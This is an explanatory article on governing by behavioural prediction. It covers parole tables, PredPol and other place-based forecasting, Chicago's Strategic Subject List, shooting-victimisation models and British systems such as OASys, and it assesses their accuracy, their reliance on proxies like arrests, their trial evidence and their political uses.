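# Behavioral prediction as an instrument of state control: accuracy, feedback, political use and safeguards

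## What governing by prediction means

Governing by prediction means using statistical estimates of what people will do, or may secretly be doing, to decide how the state treats them. A police force sends a patrol car to a street because software predicts a burglary there. A court holds a defendant in jail because his score places him among people who are often rearrested. Tax offices and welfare agencies choose whom to investigate in much the same way. The methods range from adding up points on a card to machine learning, in which software fits a formula to many past cases.

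Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the practice to the United States in the 1920s, when parole boards had wide freedom to decide how long a prisoner stayed inside and sociologists offered them statistical tables as a guide. Many of the pioneers believed in born criminals, whom they hoped to sort from the "normals" and confine. Stevenson and Cox do not think these origins settle whether the tools are acceptable today. Prediction about places came later, after criminologists saw that crime clusters in a few spots. In 1995 Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd published a randomised trial of police patrols at such "hot spots", a study listed in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The hope that algorithms could forecast the hot spots dates from about 2009. Soon afterwards the Los Angeles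 police and a local university developed the method behind PredPol, which became the most widely used program of its kind in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. China's central government set out plans for a nationwide "social credit" system in 2014 and for artificial intelligence in 2017.

It is safer to identify predictive policing by how a system works than by what it is called. David Weisburd, who chaired the workshop behind the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), opened it by noting that the field has no precise definition of predictive policing, and that people often avoid the term even for tools that fit the usual definition. Vendors now sell prediction inside larger packages of police software, under labels such as "data fusion".

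### From records to action

Every system for governing by prediction links records, a target, a model, a threshold and an official action. The parole table that the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928 is a simple example with all five.

The records were the files of men Illinois had already paroled. The target, or outcome to predict, was whether a man broke his parole. Burgess's model added up 21 equally weighted factors, including the type of offence, the man's work record and his "social type", such as hobo or gangster. In one of his tables, covering 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with the most favourable factors broke parole, compared with 76% of those with the fewest. The parole board still had to choose a threshold, the rate of failure above which the risk was too high. The action was to release the man or keep him. Illinois adopted the method in 1933, and Stevenson and Cox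 report that versions of it were the only predictive algorithms in American criminal justice for several decades.

Newer systems have longer records and more elaborate models, but what they predict still deserves the closest look. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight influential systems and distinguished what officials or firms wanted to know from what each model predicted. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, is supposed to measure the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, but it predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is supposed to find child maltreatment, but it predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be referred to the authorities several times within two years. A better model would predict these outcomes more accurately without closing the gap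 between them and what officials want to know.

The action taken in response to a prediction matters as much as the prediction itself. Nancy La Vigne, then head of the research arm of the US Justice Department, told the National Academies workshop that predictive policing includes the policing that follows the prediction. A forecast of burglaries on one block can lead the city to repair the street lights or officers to stop whoever walks past.

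### Four kinds of system

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crimes are likely, usually on a grid of small map cells. According to the National Academies, one early tool applied an idea from earthquake research, that one event raises the chance of another nearby. It used the type, time and place of past crimes to mark squares 500 feet on a side for officers to patrol. Such forecasts include no individuals' names, but people who live in the marked squares will notice the patrols.

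Person-based prediction estimates how likely a named individual is to do something or have it done to them. Operation LASER in Los Angeles gave people points for factors such as an arrest with a handgun or a gang affiliation, and gave officers the details of those who scored highest. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used a score from 0 to 500 to estimate a person's chance of being involved in a shooting. The score did not separate likely shooters from likely victims, although police would have very different reasons for visiting each.

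Anomaly flagging marks a person or vehicle for attention because the recorded pattern looks unusual, with no specific crime in view. For example, software might flag a car that crosses a city at three every morning, though the driver could be a smuggler or a baker going to work. Unlike with other kinds of system, nobody can work out how often the flags are right until somebody specifies what they are supposed to find.

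Social scoring rates people on their conduct or traits and attaches benefits or penalties to the rating. European Union law defines the term more narrowly. In its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), China's State Council aimed to have credit records covering the whole of society by 2020, with rewards for keeping trust and punishments for breaking it. Such a scheme can work with little forecasting. A tally of past conduct is enough, because the pressure comes from people knowing that the tally has consequences.

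All of these differ from identifying someone the police already want. The distinction is easy to miss because an influential 2013 guide from the research organisation RAND counted the search for the culprit in a past crime among its predictive methods. The R Street Institute rightly calls that method more an investigative aid than a forecast. When a camera matches a face to a suspect wanted on a warrant, the offence and the suspicion already exist, and officers only have to establish whether this is the right man. They can check that on the spot, but they cannot check in the same way whether a man will commit a robbery next spring.

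### Some hard cases

A speed camera detects a car that has already broken the limit and photographs its number plate, which involves no prediction. But if the highway authority chose the camera's location from a forecast of dangerous driving, that choice relied on a place-based prediction.

A bank's credit score is a clear example of person-based prediction. The American lender Upstart, one of the eight cases that Wang and colleagues studied, predicts repayment or future salary and uses the result to decide whether to lend and at what rate. This is not currently social scoring, because repayment is directly relevant to the loan and a rejected applicant loses only that loan. If a government used the same score to help decide who gets a passport or a school place, that would be social scoring, even with the same calculation.

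Tax audits are harder to classify, because any cheating has already happened when a model picks a return for audit. The model is estimating a hidden fact about the past. This still belongs with person-based prediction, because the tax office starts with a person and looks for an offence, unlike a detective investigating a known crime. If the model picks a return only because it looks unlike other returns, that is anomaly flagging. In both cases the audit is a fairly mild use of prediction, because the tax office checks the guess before imposing a penalty and the taxpayer can answer with receipts.

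Whether a watchlist is a form of prediction depends on how names are added to it. A list of people with outstanding warrants is a tool of identification, while a list of people with high scores is person-based prediction, which is why the R Street Institute calls Chicago's scheme a "watchlist". By 2016, more than 280,000 residents had scored high enough under that scheme to come to the police department's notice. An officer who sees only that a name is on a list may not know which kind of list it is.

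### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical city of 10,000 people, 100 will commit a burglary next year. The base rate, the share of the population that will commit the act being predicted, is 1%. The police give everyone a score and flag the 300 who score above a threshold.

| | Will commit a burglary | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 240 (false positives) | 300 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,660 | 9,700 |
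| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Precision, or the hit rate, is the share of flags that are correct, which in the table is 60 out of 300, or 20%. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, which is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision and recall measure different things, so a buyer needs both figures from a vendor. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either, because the system in the table is right about 97.2% of the population, while a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99%.

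Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Suppose the police raise it so that they flag only 50 people, of whom 25 are future burglars. Precision rises to 50% and recall falls to 25%. Which setting is better depends on how many harmless people one is willing to trouble to reach one burglar, which is a value judgment that cannot be derived from data.

A threshold that suits one population may also be wrong for another. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, rests on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, Wang and colleagues note, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, and the result is that courts detain too many people. (The same arithmetic becomes far harsher when a state searches a whole population for something as rare as terrorism.)

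The label "high risk" doesn't specify how likely an outcome is or why. Stevenson and Cox point out that it might mean a 45% chance of arrest for a new crime within a year, in which case 55 of every 100 people given the label would not be arrested for a new crime in that time. The percentage doesn't identify the cause of the risk either. In Stevenson and Cox's example, a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, and the obvious remedy is to feed him.

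### An arrest is a proxy for an offence

The table can be filled in only if someone knows who committed the burglaries. In practice nobody has a full list of offences or offenders, so developers use a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for what they want to predict. For predictions about people, the proxy is usually arrest.

Arrest records are a weak measure of who commits crime. Many crimes never reach the police. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a national survey of victims, the police heard of slightly under half of violent victimisations in 2024, including 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Many of the crimes that do reach the police never lead to an arrest. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) shows that police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4%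 of reported property crimes, mostly by arresting someone. Arrest records therefore miss most violent crimes and the great majority of property crimes, and they include some people who committed no crime.

The gaps in arrest data are perhaps a bigger problem for prediction because they vary from place to place. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with a single victim and a single offender. For simple assault, the least serious offence in the study, police arrested the offender in under 35% of cases in Arkansas and in 82% in Vermont. Within Tennessee, the figure was 26% in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. If two men commit the same assaults, one in each city, the man in Nashville is about twice as likely to enter the data as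 an offender, and a model trained on arrests may well rate him as more dangerous. Some of the variation may come from differences in reporting, since the researchers warn that certain agencies may not report incidents that end without an arrest.

The distortion does not always run against Black suspects. In the study, police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the difference came from Memphis, where police made few arrests of either group and where about half of all the Tennessee assaults with a Black offender took place. But for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly discover by looking for them, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face the higher risk of arrest, so no single correction will repair both kinds of data.

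Some place-based tools use calls from the public instead of arrests. This is an improvement for burglary, where the victim usually has a reason to call. Calls are still a proxy for crime, though, so the predictions depend on who is willing to call the police.

### When prediction becomes control

Officials have always made predictions, which is a sensible objection to making much of any of this. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe, a former police officer, told the National Academies workshop that sergeants used to send extra officers wherever they expected trouble, with biases of their own and no data that anyone could inspect. He is right that the fair comparison is with what police did before, and a formula can be easier to audit than a hunch. But the objection shows only that prediction need not be worse than guesswork, and it leaves open what a state can do with prediction.

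Prediction becomes an instrument of control when the state chooses the target, acts before any offence, and leaves the person unable to see or contest the judgment. The choice of target is political, because the same methods that forecast burglary can be applied to a strike or a demonstration if someone has the records. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council wanted AI to support social stability by giving early warning of major situations and promptly grasping "group cognition and psychological changes", neither of which is a crime.

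When the state acts before an offence happens, it removes the ordinary test of whether it was right. If a court jails a man because he might offend, and he does not, the court can say that jail prevented the offence, and nobody will ever count him as a false positive. Even democracies detain many people on this basis. Roughly a fifth of people incarcerated in the United States are awaiting trial, and Stevenson and Cox note that the legal case for holding them rests on prevention.

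To contest a judgment, a person needs to know that there was a score, what went into it and whom to ask for a correction. Chicago declined to disclose the variables behind its list. The Dutch government began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud in 2013, which led to false accusations against about 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Wang and colleagues write that many of the decisions rested on incorrect data and that the parents had no recourse. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the affair.

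## Predicting where crime will happen

Crime clusters in a few places and tends to recur there. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Burglars often return to a street they have found easy to burgle. All place-based prediction relies on one or both of these patterns, and the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to last week's crime compared with crime over the last few years.

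### Drawing the map

The simplest method needs only a list of past crimes with addresses. Mapping software places a small mound over each crime, highest at the address and sloping down to nothing a few hundred metres away. Where mounds overlap, their heights add up, and the tallest parts of the map are the hot spots. An analyst chooses how wide to make the mounds and how many months of crime to include. Wide mounds make crime concentrated on one corner look spread across the neighbourhood, while very narrow ones show little more than the original addresses. This density map shows past crime, so using it as a forecast means assuming that next month will look like the past year.

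PredPol's model, the one borrowed from earthquake research, treats recent crimes separately. Its technical name is "epidemic-type aftershock sequence", or ETAS, and statisticians call such processes self-exciting. For each square cell on the map, the software calculates an expected rate of crime:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the cell at time t, and μ is the cell's background rate, which reflects lasting conditions such as a badly lit car park. The sum runs over past crimes in the cell, and tᵢ is the day of crime i. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. Fuller versions also count crimes in neighbouring cells, with less weight for those further away.

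Suppose that one burglary sets off 0.2 more on average (θ = 0.2) and that the effect fades over about ten days (ω = 0.1). Cell A has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year, and has had none lately. Cell B has a background rate of 0.01 but had burglaries one day ago and five days ago. Yesterday's burglary adds 0.018 and the older one adds 0.012, which brings cell B's rate to 0.040. That is twice the expected rate of cell A, so cell B gets the patrol. If two weeks pass without another burglary, cell B's rate falls to about 0.017 and cell A ranks higher again. Even at its peak, cell B had only about a 4% chance of a burglary on a given day.

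The software estimates μ, θ and ω from old crime reports, which don't record whether one burglary led to another. It starts with guesses for the three values and uses them to calculate how likely it is that each earlier burglary led to each later one. It then revises the values to fit those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values barely change. Before each shift, it ranks the cells and gives officers the top ones.

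Other methods add information about the place. Researchers at Rutgers University developed risk terrain modelling, which compares crime records with land use to find features associated with crime. In Newark, New Jersey, the analysis showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and a local housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first. A density map would have marked the same lots, but it would not have indicated that vacancy might have contributed to the assaults.

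### How often the forecasts come true

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000, provided an unusually clean test of PredPol because its police bought the software but largely ignored it. Patrols normally make accuracy hard to measure, since if officers visit a predicted location and no crime follows, either the forecast was wrong or the officers deterred a crime. Plainfield officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations during the test period, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

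The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) compared the other 23,631 predictions with the city's crime reports from late February to mid-December 2018. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type, inside the box, during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. It also enlarged the boxes from about 500 feet on a side to 600, which favoured the software. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime, a hit rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software treated as one category, and 0.1% for burglary.

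These figures are low in large part because the software issued so many predictions: 80 a day, in a city that had 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. A perfect forecaster that had to issue as many predictions, with one matching each crime, would have had a hit rate of 1.4%. A hit rate of 0.5% is poor, but it should be compared with about 1.4%, not 100%.

A fairer test is how much crime fell inside the boxes relative to the area they covered. Plainfield covers about six square miles, which allows a rough estimate.

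| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions issued | 5,766 | 10,141 |
| Hit rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes inside a matching box | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Share of the city's area and hours inside boxes | about 2% | about 3.4% |

Boxes placed at random would have caught about 2% of the robberies and assaults and 3.4% of the burglaries. The software did roughly seven times as well as chance for robbery and assault, and twice as well for burglary, where it had a total of eight hits. The Markup's conclusion that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

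But police chiefs don't choose patrols at random, so the comparison that matters is with a plain list of last year's worst blocks, covering the same area for the same hours. In Seattle, the worst 4.5% of blocks had eleven times their proportional share of crime. That figure overstates how well such a list would predict crime, because the researchers picked the blocks after the crimes had happened, but it suggests that seven times chance is unremarkable. The Markup did not test such a list in Plainfield, so its results can't show whether PredPol predicted crime better than an experienced sergeant could. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make predictions similar to PredPol's from training and experience.

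The low hit rate does matter to an officer deciding how to spend a shift. When Plainfield's officers happened to be in a predicted box, they stayed for about 20 minutes on average. At a hit rate of 0.6%, an officer making visits of that length to robbery boxes would be present for the start of a robbery or assault about once in 6,000 visits. Such patrols would rarely catch anyone in the act. If they reduce crime, they do so by deterrence, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

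A much higher number became famous in 2022, when Victoria Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues published *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities*. Their model forecast crime in Chicago a week ahead in tiles about 1,000 feet across, and news reports called it 90% accurate. The 90% measured how well the model ranked tiles by risk. Given one tile that will have a crime and one that will not, a model with that score rates the first as riskier nine times in ten. Such a model could flag 80% of the tiles with crimes and also about 17% of those without. If one tile in a hundred has a crime in a given week, fewer than one flag in twenty would then be correct. The same model can therefore have a ranking score of 90% and a hit rate of a few per cent, and vendors have an obvious reason to advertise the ranking score.

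### Whether the patrols reduce crime

Only a field trial can show whether forecasting reduces crime. An accurate forecast has no effect unless police act on it, and a mediocre one might still send officers to streets where they do some good. The trial with the most favourable results also had the closest ties to the product's makers. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the ETAS model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of the police in Kent, England. Founders of PredPol and officers from both forces helped write the paper.

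The researchers compared the algorithm with each force's own crime analysts. In Los Angeles, officers were randomly assigned boxes from either the algorithm or an analyst each day, and did not know which they had received. Across the two forces, the algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. The estimated effect on crime comes from Los Angeles alone. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, reports that patrols using the algorithm's boxes reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4% for every 1,000 minutes of patrol, compared with patrols using the analysts' boxes. The analyst-directed patrols had no significant effect.

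CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of police research at George Mason University, rates the study "very rigorous", and the random assignment justifies that rating. But the 7.4% is a rate per minute of patrol, and the researchers randomised the boxes but not how long officers patrolled them. On a day with a lot of crime, emergency calls pull officers away from optional patrols, which could make patrol time look more effective at preventing crime than it is. The same bias should have affected the analysts' days, when no effect appeared, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The result is evidence for the software, though it would be stronger if people with no stake in the product had repeated the study.

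In an earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, the police department built its own statistical model instead of buying one, and RAND evaluated it in 2014. Three districts used the model to direct patrols against property crime for seven months, while three control districts kept using ordinary crime maps. RAND found no statistically significant difference. In one case, where the department had assigned an officer to the project full-time, property crime fell by 35% in the first four months, but the effect did not last. The evaluators partly blamed the department for not keeping up the patrols that the plan required. The missed patrols make the trial a weaker test of the model, but they still count against the programme, because any city that buys such a system will have to run it with its own busy officers.

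Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues ran a larger experiment in Philadelphia with HunchLab, a program from the local software company Azavea. They divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first, officers only knew where the predicted cells were. Marked cars patrolled the cells in the second group and unmarked cars in the third, while the fourth was a control. Property crime in the predicted cells fell by 31% with marked cars, with no sign that it had moved elsewhere. Unmarked cars had no detectable effect. None of the approaches worked against violent crime, which rose by 24% during the marked patrols, although the number of crimes was very small.

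*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review, describes the 31% fall as significant. The Philadelphia researchers more cautiously wrote that the experiment had worked practically but not statistically. Small cells contain so few crimes that a large fall can occur by chance. If a trial covers cells with ten expected burglaries, a true cut of 31% leaves about seven, but chance alone produces seven or fewer more than one time in five. Police find such precise forecasts attractive, but their benefits are very hard to demonstrate, even in a city with as much crime as Philadelphia.

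The review found 161 studies of predictive models that combine several sources of data, but only six tested a model in the field. It excluded models that use police crime records alone, so the PredPol trials are not among the six. All but the Shreveport study reported some benefit, though the one from Nashville had no control group. The other 155 studies tested models or risk factors on old data. Of the 134 that tested a full prediction model, 130 reported favourable results, but the reviewers suspect that failures usually go unpublished. They conclude that nobody can yet say whether this kind of policing is effective.

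### What the software adds

Defenders of place-based prediction have a good argument even if they accept most of these criticisms. Crime is highly concentrated, police have to patrol somewhere, and criminologists broadly agree that patrolling hot spots reduces crime. A forecast that sends officers to risky streets should therefore do some good even if it is wrong about the particular day. On this view, the Plainfield hit rate is irrelevant because no one expects a crime in every box.

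The argument is sound, but it supports hot-spot policing, which a police department can do with little technology and without buying a forecast. In one of the six field studies in the review, Anthony Braga and Brenda Bond ranked places in Lowell, Massachusetts, by the number of emergency calls and adjusted the boundaries using what officers knew about them. This gave 34 hot spots covering 2.7% of the city. Half of them, chosen at random, received policing plans suited to their local problems. Calls about crime and disorder fell by 19.8% there, with no significant rise in the surrounding streets.

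To show that software adds something, a trial has to compare it with a simpler way of choosing the same number of places. The Philadelphia trial did not do this, because its control districts had no special patrols. The 31% fall there may show only that marked police cars deter thieves. The Shreveport trial made the comparison and found no difference. In Los Angeles, the software did better than human analysts, but an automatic list of the cells with the most crime in the previous year might have done so too.

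The dispute is about how much of a cell's risk comes from the background rate, μ, and how much from recent events. Where the background rate dominates, the self-exciting model and the density map will pick nearly the same cells. Where burglaries come in quick bursts, police can use the model to send a patrol to a street that would not make the annual list until the burglars had moved on. The case for PredPol's method is therefore strongest for property crime, which the Los Angeles trial measured. In Plainfield, however, its predictions were worst for burglary.

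Choosing a different outcome to predict may help more than refining the forecast. In another of the review's six studies, police in Indianapolis patrolled places that scored high for "social harm", a measure that combined crime, drug overdoses and the estimated cost of each crime. Violent crime fell significantly in those places but not in ordinary crime hot spots, and the researchers found no disproportionate rise in arrests of minorities. The researchers included George Mohler, the lead author of the Los Angeles trial.

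A wrong forecast can harm people as well as waste petrol. David Weisburd reviewed one of the founders' early papers favourably in 2011, but he told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." If crime records overstate the danger of a neighbourhood, its residents will unfairly face more patrols.

### Who uses it now

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab in 2018. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not acquired Geolitica's crime-prediction code. Geolitica had been moving towards software for managing patrols. San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest of the three service levels Geolitica offered it, and only the most expensive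 included automated daily guidance on where to patrol.

Britain is moving the other way. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (February 2025) found that at least 33 British police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used some kind of crime prediction. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. The count includes past use and fairly simple mapping, so it does not mean that 32 forces run something like PredPol. Thames Valley Police, for example, has had an app since 2020 that directs officers to places with a lot of serious violence, according to the College of Policing's *Crime hot spots mobile phone app* (2023).

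Amnesty wants such systems banned. It found no conclusive evidence that hot-spot mapping in Essex had affected crime, and it says that a West Midlands system for predicting knife crime and serious violence was wrong eight times out of ten. Being right two times in ten would still be far more accurate than the predictions in Plainfield. Whether it is a good result depends on the size of the areas and the length of the forecast, since it is easy to predict that a large city centre will have a stabbing within a year.

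In August 2025 the national government announced its own real-time crime map of England and Wales in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (2025). The map is intended to "detect, track and predict" knife crime and other offences by 2030, and teams had £4 million to produce prototypes by April 2026. It is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". If the map uses those patterns to mark a street because of who lives there rather than what has happened there, it comes close to predicting the behaviour of individuals.

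Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes the second phase, which began in April 2026 under UK Research and Innovation, the state's research funder. Researchers are to refine the map to street level and run local pilots that aim to cut the targeted crimes by 30%, starting with knife crime.

Police already use a simpler map. According to the government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (2026), the Home Office has given them a national map of knife crime divided into hexagons of 0.1 square kilometres, about four times the size of a PredPol cell. The 27 forces that account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales are also getting more than £26 million for patrols, cameras, knife detectors and live facial recognition in the worst places. The Home Office's *Protecting lives, building hope* (2026), the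 plan behind this spending, says that knife crime clusters in small areas "over multiple years". If so, a simple count of past stabbings should identify most of the streets where more will happen, and an AI forecast will have to improve on that count to be worth using.

The hot-spot funding was still expanding police activity in November 2026, when the Home Office began advertising extra patrols and facial recognition in parts of Westminster and Croydon. Those two and 16 other London boroughs have received over £8.1 million, according to the Home Office's *‘No Place for Knives’ campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026). It also reports that knife crime has fallen by 11% since the general election of July 2024, but the fall had already reached 8% by September 2025, before the fund existed. The new pilots could give better evidence if they send the same patrols to streets selected by the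 AI map and streets selected from an ordinary list of past offences, then compare the results. If the comparison streets get no extra patrols, any reduction in crime caused by the patrols will be wrongly attributed to the map.

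## Predicting what a person will do

Shootings cluster among people as well as places. In the year from March 2013, 79% of Chicago's 405 homicide victims had a criminal history, and about one in six were linked through shared arrests to an earlier homicide victim. Chicago's police hoped to use such links to identify the next victims early enough to help them.

### Two numbers about each person

The first version of the city's Strategic Subject List used only two numbers about each person, according to *Predictions put into practice*, RAND's evaluation of the pilot (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). These were the person's counts of first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police arrest Andre and Ben together and somebody later kills Ben, Andre has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. A third man whom police once arrested with Andre has a second-degree link, even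 if he never met Ben. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose faster with every extra link. For people with many links, the curve gave odds of death thousands of times those of the general public. The researchers capped the score at 500 times the public's odds, because the higher figures probably reflected the shape of the curve more than real danger.

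Each police district was to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone else with the maximum score. Headquarters then changed the selection using its own intelligence, and the final list had 426 people. The list's record is therefore not a test of the formula alone.

Over the next year, three of the 426 people on the list died by homicide. That is 0.7%, compared with 0.003% of Chicagoans who had no criminal record, so the links have some predictive value. But the list missed 402 of the year's 405 victims, and more than 99% of those on it survived.

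The evaluators also tested whether being on the list changed what happened to people. Because the police would not choose names at random, Saunders and her colleagues compared the listed people with 17,754 other arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests and risk score. People on the list were no less likely than this group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

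That last figure rests on nine arrests in one group and five in the other, so its size is very uncertain. The police department's explanation is more informative. Officers told the evaluators that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects, even though the formula estimated people's risk of being killed.

In the pilot, headquarters let each district commander decide how to use the list, and more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations at management meetings did not mention it. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it. Even a perfectly accurate list might have saved nobody under those conditions, so the evaluation can't be used to separate the effect of weak predictions from the effect of having no plan for using them.

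### What a score did to people

The list grew from 426 names to 399,412 by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By then the model scored everyone the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation. Its fifth version used age at latest arrest, past injuries as a victim of shootings or assaults, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score. The model did not score gunshot victims who had never been arrested, because the department assigned identification numbers only to people it had arrested.

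Police used the scores for both help and punishment. Someone with a high score could receive a "custom notification", in which the department warned him of his risk and offered social services. After that warning, he could face harsher charges if police arrested him again, even if no court had ever convicted him of anything. District commanders could also consider the score when selecting people for a programme of tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors and other agencies could read them.

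Many of those readers misunderstood the scores. One district commander guessed that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, when the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed members. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when a successor model replaced them, so someone could stay out of trouble for two years without lowering his score.

The successor sorted people into five tiers. At the workshop on which the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) is based, John Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, said that people in the top tier had a predicted 27–35% chance of shooting someone or being shot within 18 months. By that estimate, most people even in the top tier would neither shoot anyone nor be shot in that period. Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

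### Predicting victims in order to help them

A later model used the same police department's records with much better results. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) predicted only who would be shot. They left out who would shoot because arrests are an especially poor proxy for that. Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than one in ten non-fatal shootings. By contrast, nearly all gunshot victims go to hospital, and Illinois hospitals must report them.

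The researchers built 1,411 variables from 20 years of records, including each person's arrests and injuries and those of people connected to him through past incidents. Their method, gradient boosting, adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They trained it on earlier periods and tested its predictions for 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018, basing those predictions only on records from before that period.

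| Group | Outcome | Period | Share of the group | Share of all the city's victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 list, 426 people | Killed | 12 months | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2013 list, 426 people | Shot, or arrested for a shooting | 12 months | 6.8% | – |
| Later model, top 500 | Shot | 18 months | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Later model, top 4,244 | Shot | 18 months | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The later model was clearly better than the earlier list, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Comparing 16.6% with 0.7% would exaggerate the difference, because most people who are shot survive and the later study ran for longer. A fairer comparison is about 11% a year for the later model and 6.8% for the earlier list, which includes suspects as well as victims.

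The model's recall was still low. The 500 people it ranked at highest risk included 83 of the 4,244 people shot in the city during the period, and a third of all victims had too little recent contact with the police to receive a prediction. On average, the model did not overestimate the risk for Black residents, a common concern with police data, but it somewhat overestimated the risk for Hispanic men near the top of the ranking. Selecting the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk would still yield mostly young Black men and almost no women.

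The errors are a reason to offer help rather than send police. Of the 500 people ranked at highest risk, 417 were not shot. Offering all 500 a place in a social programme wastes some money on people who would have been safe anyway, but sending police to stop them harms those 417 people over a danger they were more likely to suffer than to cause. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of each gunshot injury at $2.3 million. On that figure, a programme that halved the risk for the top 500 would be worth up to $190,900 per person, though a programme still has to be shown to work.

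### Scoring everyone in the system

England and Wales score people on a much larger scale, though mostly after a conviction. In *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, the civil liberties group Statewatch describes the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prisons and probation services have used since 2001. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, or more than 1,300 a day. The database held over seven million scores.

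The basic calculator uses little more than a person's sex and criminal record, including the type of offence, the number of previous sanctions, and their age at the first sanction and at the current conviction. It estimates the percentage chance of proven reoffending within one year and within two. Other calculators combine that result with an official's judgments about the person's housing, work, drug use, temper and attitudes. The scores can influence bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to courses.

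An official evaluation published in 2015 found that the scores predicted reoffending less accurately for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for White ones. Actual reoffending was also significantly below the predicted rate. Undetected crime does not explain that gap, because the scores were meant to predict only proven reoffending. Prisoners told Statewatch that the judgments contained errors, including the wrong offence and unsupported "gang" labels, and that it was hard to have them removed.

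OASys was due to be replaced in 2026, but the change has been gradual. In October 2025 a minister said that officials were testing the new service, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, in four probation regions (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). The part used for writing sentence plans came into national use in April 2026 (UK government, *Prisons and probation*). The risk assessment seems to have taken longer, since a contract notice from August 2026 still said the service "will replace OASys" (D3 Tenders, *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project*).

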